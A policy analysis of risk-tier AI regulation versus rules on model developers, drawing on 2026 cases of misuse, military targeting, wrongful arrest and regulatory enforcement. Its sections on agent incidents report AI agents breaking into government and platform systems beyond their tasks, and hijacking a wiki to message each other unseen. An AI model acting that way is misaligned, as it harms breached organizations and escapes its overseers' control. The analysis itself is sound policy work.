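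Colorado replaced its original duties before they took effect, so its experience doesn't show whether companies would have carried them out. It does show how hard it is to keep expensive duties in place until they start. State senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News that the first law was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The Trump administration had also made Colorado's law a main target in its campaign against state AI rules. That campaign also threatens state laws on developers, so the repeal is poor evidence against use tiers in particular.

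### Safeguards that need staff

Several of the US minimum practices require staff time, because a colleague must review the impact assessment, a trained operator must oversee the system, and someone must hear appeals. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department said in October 2026 that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop. The official may not have been talking about high-impact uses, but those uses depend on the same workforce.

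Agencies often turn to AI because they lack staff. The health department cited a shortage of reviewers to explain its backlog of child safety reports. An office that automates work for that reason will probably have few people to check the software, so the safeguard may be weakest where the agency most wants the tool.

Specialists are scarce as well. Brookings counted only 160 federal advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Contractors helped build 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies reported an origin. An agency that neither built a tool nor employs anyone who understands it will struggle to test it and probably have to rely on the vendor's results.

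A law without tiers would need the same people, and possibly more of them. Guaranteeing a human reviewer for every significant decision takes fairly little staff time if few people appeal and the office still has experienced caseworkers. If the office has replaced most of them with a chatbot, the reviewer may have time for little more than reading the chatbot's summary.

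## Which harms occur outside any listed use

Poor staffing and weak enforcement matter only for uses that belong in a tier. Critics of tiers argue that the worst harms of general-purpose models have no use case to classify, so even honest and careful classification would miss them. Recent cases fall into four groups: people misusing a model on purpose, agents doing things nobody asked for, uses that lawmakers deliberately left out, and listed uses that did harm anyway.

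### Deliberate misuse

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind two propaganda campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that set up a fake research organization in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the claims spread far enough to draw official denials. In the Iranian campaign, the operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, using ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors.

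Part of this is a listed use. Annex III of the EU's AI Act covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, and some of the Russian work seemed designed to affect politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The Act does not protect voters there, but the result would have been much the same if the operators had targeted an election in Poland. They would have had to classify their own use, and people who used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on Russia probably would not have done so.

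Putting the duties on OpenAI instead would not have helped much. The high-risk duties, such as accuracy tests and technical documentation, mostly address the risk that a system works badly, and ChatGPT worked well for the propagandists. It is also hard to judge intent from the text alone, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of the activity it investigates in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive.

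OpenAI stopped the two campaigns from using ChatGPT by monitoring its own service, sometimes with outside help. According to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp prompted the company to investigate a Cambodian network running investment, romance and gambling scams. Such monitoring can be slow. Articles by one of the fake Iranian journalists appeared from July 2025 to October 2026.

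The harm is hard to measure but was probably modest. OpenAI thinks both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the details support it. The Russian center's human staff seem to have produced most of its publications, and the Iranian social media comments attracted few likes or replies. The planted articles may have drawn more attention, since one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

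### An agent that broke into a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

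| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, reads the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness |
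| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials |
| 24 September | The public |

OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to report it. It told reporters and the government that it had wanted to give a full account first. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. According to the same article, OpenAI's agents also breached a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department.

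The damage seems to have been small. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records. The breach matters more as a warning, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

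A risk tier would almost certainly not have covered this incident. Looking up spending figures is not high-risk under any of the schemes, and the harm came from how the agent went about the task. There was also no customer to classify the use, because the access happened during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A lawyer might argue that running an agent on the live internet counts as real-world testing, but the task would still have been low-risk.

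Lawmakers could add "agents with live internet access" to a list of high-risk uses. That might work, but it would regulate what a system can do rather than how it is used, and it would cover an agent that books restaurants as well as one that researches health spending. OpenAI's own remedy, which did not require anyone to classify a task, was to cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, give agents stored copies of web pages instead, and add monitoring that it thinks would have alerted staff to the Australian activity.

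Similar cases are fairly common. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organizations.

### Military and intelligence uses

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and international law is a better framework for armed forces. If a government also uses a military system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to the policing. The exclusion covers systems but not models, so a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU keeps its duties as a model provider even if an army is among its customers. Those duties don't control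 what the army does with the model.

In the United States, the 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget exempts AI that forms part of a national security system. The exemption depends on the system, not the agency, so software that the Defense Department uses to hire office staff can still be subject to the memo's minimum practices. For national security systems, the memo refers agencies to other policies, such as the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy and its directive on autonomous weapons. Tiers are possible for these systems too. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for national security AI has its own prohibited and high-impact uses, although the 2025 memo does not name it.

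The most serious case in this group is a missile strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, intelligence and command software from Palantir.

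The Pentagon had not released the findings of its internal review by 26 November. The public account comes from officials who spoke to journalists. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the review described a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI. Other press reports cite outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision.

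Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir and the officials could both be right, because software that works as designed can still recommend the wrong target if its data are out of date.

It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model was involved. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Iran has accused the United States of using both in the war (International Business Times, *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War*, 2026). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The unreleased review might show which data Maven relied on, how long anyone had to check the target, and who ignored the warnings. Members of Congress demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers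 demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

Choosing targets would have been easy to classify. It would be in the top tier of any list that included it, but lawmakers and officials left it out. It is much less certain that a tier's duties would have saved the school. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Staff work in parallel and prepare many targets in advance, so that isn't the time each one got, but Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that the time for human review is exceedingly small. At that speed, staff could follow a rule requiring human approval without protecting anyone.

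Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, puts more weight on whether anyone checks the results afterwards, and says that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians. A risk tier could require both the checks and the features. But similar mistakes happened long before AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

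### A wrongful arrest in New York

The last group consists of uses that are on the lists, such as the facial recognition search that led to the arrest of Trevis Williams. In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan told the police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Detectives ran a security camera image through facial recognition software, which returned several possible matches, including Williams. The woman then picked him out of a photo lineup. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Williams was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and that his phone's location data put him miles away. The police held him for more than two days in April, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

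Identifying suspects by their faces is high-risk under the EU's AI Act and presumed high-impact for US federal agencies, but neither set of rules binds New York's police. The department's own safeguard is that a match is only a lead and cannot justify an arrest by itself. Detectives formally followed that rule, because a witness had also identified Williams. But her identification wasn't independent evidence, because the software had picked him out for looking like the man in the video, and a witness who had seen that man was quite likely to choose him too.

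The EU's high-risk tier has a stricter version of this safeguard, which requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. Even this might not have helped Williams, since two people comparing photographs could both have seen a resemblance. Someone needed to compare his height with the description. The safeguard was poorly designed and carried out, and a longer list of uses would not have fixed that.

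Facial recognition software performs one task, so this arrest is not evidence about whether tiers suit general-purpose models. Equally well-documented cases of an office chatbot wrongly refusing someone a job or a benefit are harder to find. They may be rare, or the people affected may never find out.

### What incident data exist

Nobody keeps a complete count of the harm AI does. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023, but the count also rises when journalists write more about AI. Most other evidence comes from developers' disclosures, leaks, audits and court cases, each of which has a different bias.

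| Where the harm arises | Who is likely to reveal it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | The model provider, after banning accounts | Accounts it didn't notice, and models people run on their own computers |
| Agents exceeding their task | The developer, after searching its records | Cases at companies that don't search or don't publish |
| Military and intelligence uses | Officials who talk to journalists | Most things |
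| Listed uses | The person harmed, an auditor or a court | Decisions whose victims don't know that software was involved |

A developer that doesn't look for incidents can have a cleaner record in these sources than one that does. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed old activity after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI also decides which incidents are serious enough to publish, using its own disclosure framework, which Forlini (2026) describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. It considered the fourth Australian incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, too minor to meet its criterion.

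The published cases are a tiny part of the total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. OpenAI had published 19 by mid-October, which would be about one in a thousand if 20,000 of the episodes were at OpenAI. Most of the others are probably trivial, but outsiders cannot check this.

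Harm within listed uses is probably the most undercounted. Williams knew that the police had the wrong man, but rejected job applicants often don't know that software was involved. If hiring software wrongly rejected 1% of 10 million applications, it would harm 100,000 people, and perhaps none of them would report it.

### Where most of the harm arises

Which harm is largest depends on what one counts. Agents exceeding their tasks account for by far the most known episodes. The Minab strike caused more deaths than everything else described here. Ordinary decisions about jobs, credit and benefits could well affect the most people, but nobody has measured how many.

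If most harm comes from misuse and runaway agents, tiers miss the main danger, and no improvement to the list would change that. Supporters of this view can point out that nearly all documented cases in which a general-purpose model clearly played a part belong to those two groups. The Minab and Williams cases do not count against this, because Claude's role at Minab is unknown and the software in the Williams case was not general-purpose. Supporters also expect the harm to grow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders, which argues that the newest models have dangerous cyberattack abilities and that AI systems have already attacked European IT systems after their developers lost control of them.

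If most harm comes from excluded uses and from listed uses with poor safeguards, the problem is scope and enforcement, and lawmakers could fix much of it without giving up tiers. The serious harms recorded so far support this reading. The deaths at Minab and Williams's two days in custody came from uses that anyone could have listed, while the published misuse and agent cases mostly caused embarrassment, investigations and repair work.

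The first reading better accounts for what could happen next. An agent as determined as the one in Australia, but with a more sensitive target, could do much more damage, and its task might look just as harmless. That is a good reason for rules that don't depend on the task, but a weaker reason to drop tiers, because providers can see misuse and runaway agents much more easily than they can see a caseworker relying too heavily on a chatbot. The small number of documented cases from offices is therefore weak evidence of how often they happen.

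If the Pentagon finds that people relied on old maps and that Maven added little, a tier for AI would have had little to do with the strike, and the remaining evidence for blaming scope would be much weaker.

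## Whether rules on models and developers have worked better

No risk tier would have covered the AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers in 2026. Rules on models and developers should cover such cases better because they apply regardless of the task. Like the tiers, though, they work only if the duties are clear, companies follow them, and someone checks.

Rules on models and developers have a short record. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's model rules only since 2 August 2026, and California's law took effect in January, while New York City has regulated hiring software since 2023. But a few months of evidence about OpenAI can be more informative than three years of evidence about employers, because the newer rules cover a few dozen mostly well-known companies that journalists and campaigners watch closely, while New York's law covers an unknown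 number of employers whose software outsiders can't see.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's voluntary Code in August 2025, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, claiming the Code restricts innovation. None of the best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, is on the list.

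Signing the Code doesn't show that a company follows it, and companies that refuse to sign have the same legal duties. The main practical difference is that the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. The safety chapter matters only to the few signatories whose models carry systemic risk.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models are somewhat clearer than those for high-risk systems. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the high-risk standards, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by then, but their developers had the Code. The Code also has gaps. The Commission's report on responsibility for risk inside companies came out only in late October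 2026, almost 15 months after the duties began.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says it prefers to start with private technical talks with developers.

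The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, July 2026) reported that it had 145 staff, including 34 on compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy group, for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Still, if ten companies have models with systemic risk, the present safety team has nearly four people for each, which is more than any regulator of hiring software could expect.

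The Commission first used its powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it had asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Some of them had not published the required summary of their training data, and Euractiv had earlier found that many developers' summaries lacked detail or were missing.

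That is the best evidence so far that companies are breaking the EU's model rules, and it is easier to interpret than a missing bias audit in New York. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary, so a provider can't avoid the duty by reclassifying a use. Models already on the market in August 2025 have longer to comply, but anyone can look up a model's release date.

### The agent incidents

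OpenAI's agents were a harder test of the rules on models and developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how the agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. It has also filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when.

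The date matters because the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. Regulators would still want early warning of agents that misbehave without doing damage.

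Reporting worked better for the July attack on Hugging Face and for the attacks by Anthropic's models on three organizations. An EU official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext.

In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information. The questions that Uuk summarized in late November cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

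According to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case or fined any developer under the model rules by early December.

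A case might fail on scope. The Act exempts research, and its duties for models begin when a company puts one on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that it never released. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have doubted that the Act covers this. If the experts are right, the model rules missed these agents for much the same reason as the tiers did, because the duties begin only after a model can already cause harm.

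### Developers' own declarations

In the open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarizes, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including how much computation a company used and how its models did in safety tests.

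The complaint seems fair. A developer decides how to test its model for dangerous abilities, runs the tests and describes the results. The Commission can demand access and repeat the tests, but there is no public sign that it has. Self-declaration is also a problem for risk tiers, where a company can escape the duties altogether by misjudging its own product. A developer above the computation threshold can't exempt itself, so it can more easily mislead the Commission about how well it meets its duties than about whether it has them.

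### California's first year

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The companies post the frameworks on their own websites. Anthropic, for example, published one for this law in December 2025.

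The evidence on whether developers follow these rules comes mostly from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. In February, the group said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with high cybersecurity risk, without those safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a second allegation from the group in September, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control.

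Neither allegation proves a violation, but the second should be much easier to settle because it only requires checking whether a company published a document. The first depends on how to interpret a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself. This gives developers a reason to write vague rules, since it is hard to show that they broke one. SB 53 requires them to publish and justify material changes to a framework, which makes it harder to weaken one quietly but does nothing about a framework that was vague from the start.

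The public cannot yet see how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is due in 2027. The best-known incidents of 2026 probably won't be in it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger the law because it lacked the consequences that the law requires. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to make it stricter. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and a broader bill that the governor had vetoed, and he thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower one, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

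Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53 (McGuireWoods, 2025). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (ABC 10 News San Diego, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

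Public nuisance claims are much older than SB 53, so the state could have brought that part of the case without the new law. Similarly, attorneys general from several states told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December. The penalties are small. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

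### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Both laws rely heavily on developers' own safety frameworks, so the quality of those frameworks matters. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other 11 would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or which abilities would make it pause development.

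In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a broader set of grades, the AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts graded eight companies on more than 30 indicators, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got Ds. The grades depend on what the institute thinks a careful company should do, and many engineers would choose other criteria. SaferAI, which also campaigns for strict rules, ranked the companies in a similar order, and neither group found one that came close to meeting its standard.

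These scores mainly measure what companies say they will do, so a company that breaks a strong framework could outscore one that follows a weak framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closest to measuring follow-through. It compared the public conduct of 16 companies with promises they made in 2023. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft, though some may have good security that they prefer not to describe. There have also been clear lapses, such as xAI missing its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework, which it published in August.

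Under SB 53, a developer whose framework scored 10% has an easier duty than one whose framework scored 35%. New York's audit rule has a similar flaw, since an employer can comply with an audit that reveals little about bias. In both cases, a regulator could enforce the law perfectly and still learn less than it needs to.

### One model, four events

We can compare the two kinds of rule directly by following one model. Suppose its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, has revenue above $500 million, signed the Code and sells an office assistant built on the model in Europe and the United States. Four things happen in December 2026.

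| Event | First specific rule in the EU | First specific rule in the US | Who must act | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter ranks applicants | High-risk duties, but only from December 2027 | New York City's audit rule, if the employer is there and the ranking counts most | The employer; from December 2027 usually also the assistant's provider | Probably nobody |
| An agency drafts benefit refusals | High-risk duties, but only from December 2027 | Minimum practices, if the agency is federal and the draft is a principal basis for the decision | The agency; in the EU later also the provider | The claimant |
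| A criminal writes scam messages | None aimed at a single scam | None aimed at a single scam | The police, and the developer under its own usage policy | The victim, or the developer's monitoring |
| An agent breaks into a database | Model rules on systemic risk, if the model is on the market | SB 53, but only if someone is hurt | The developer | The database's owner, outside researchers, or the developer months later |

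General laws on discrimination, privacy, fraud and hacking apply throughout, but they don't make anyone check the AI beforehand.

Suppose the recruiter has 400 applicants and interviews the 20 at the top of the list. The developer may have met all its duties by documenting the model, publishing its training summary and testing whether it helps with weapons. None of that would show whether the assistant marks down people with foreign names. Only comparing how it ranks different groups would show that, and the employer has to do the comparison or pay for it.

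The agency's mistakes are easier to find, because a refused claimant gets a letter and can appeal. From December 2027, certain organizations in the EU, including public offices that use high-risk systems, must also assess the effects on people's rights before they start and send the results to the national authority. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk. The authority would then know about the system before the first refusal, but only if the agency recognizes its use as high-risk. The use may not be high-risk if caseworkers really decide each claim first and the assistant only words the letter.

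The scammer won't classify their use of a model by risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and cyberattacks among the large-scale risks that the most advanced developers must address, so the developer should have some defenses. But one gang's scam is too small to count as a systemic risk, and SB 53 focuses on deaths and billion-dollar losses. In practice, the gang is stopped when the developer's abuse team closes its accounts or a bank blocks a payment. If the gang runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer has no account to close, and only the bank can stop it.

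Which reporting rules apply to the agent's break-in depends mostly on whether it happens during a customer's use or the developer's own testing. If a customer asks the agent to compare suppliers' prices and it breaks into a supplier's database, the model is already on the market, and the developer would probably have five days after learning of the break-in to tell the AI Office under the Code. In California, the developer would have to report it only if someone died or was injured. If the same model broke in during the developer's own testing, the EU deadline might not apply either, and the supplier might have to find out for itself who had accessed its database.
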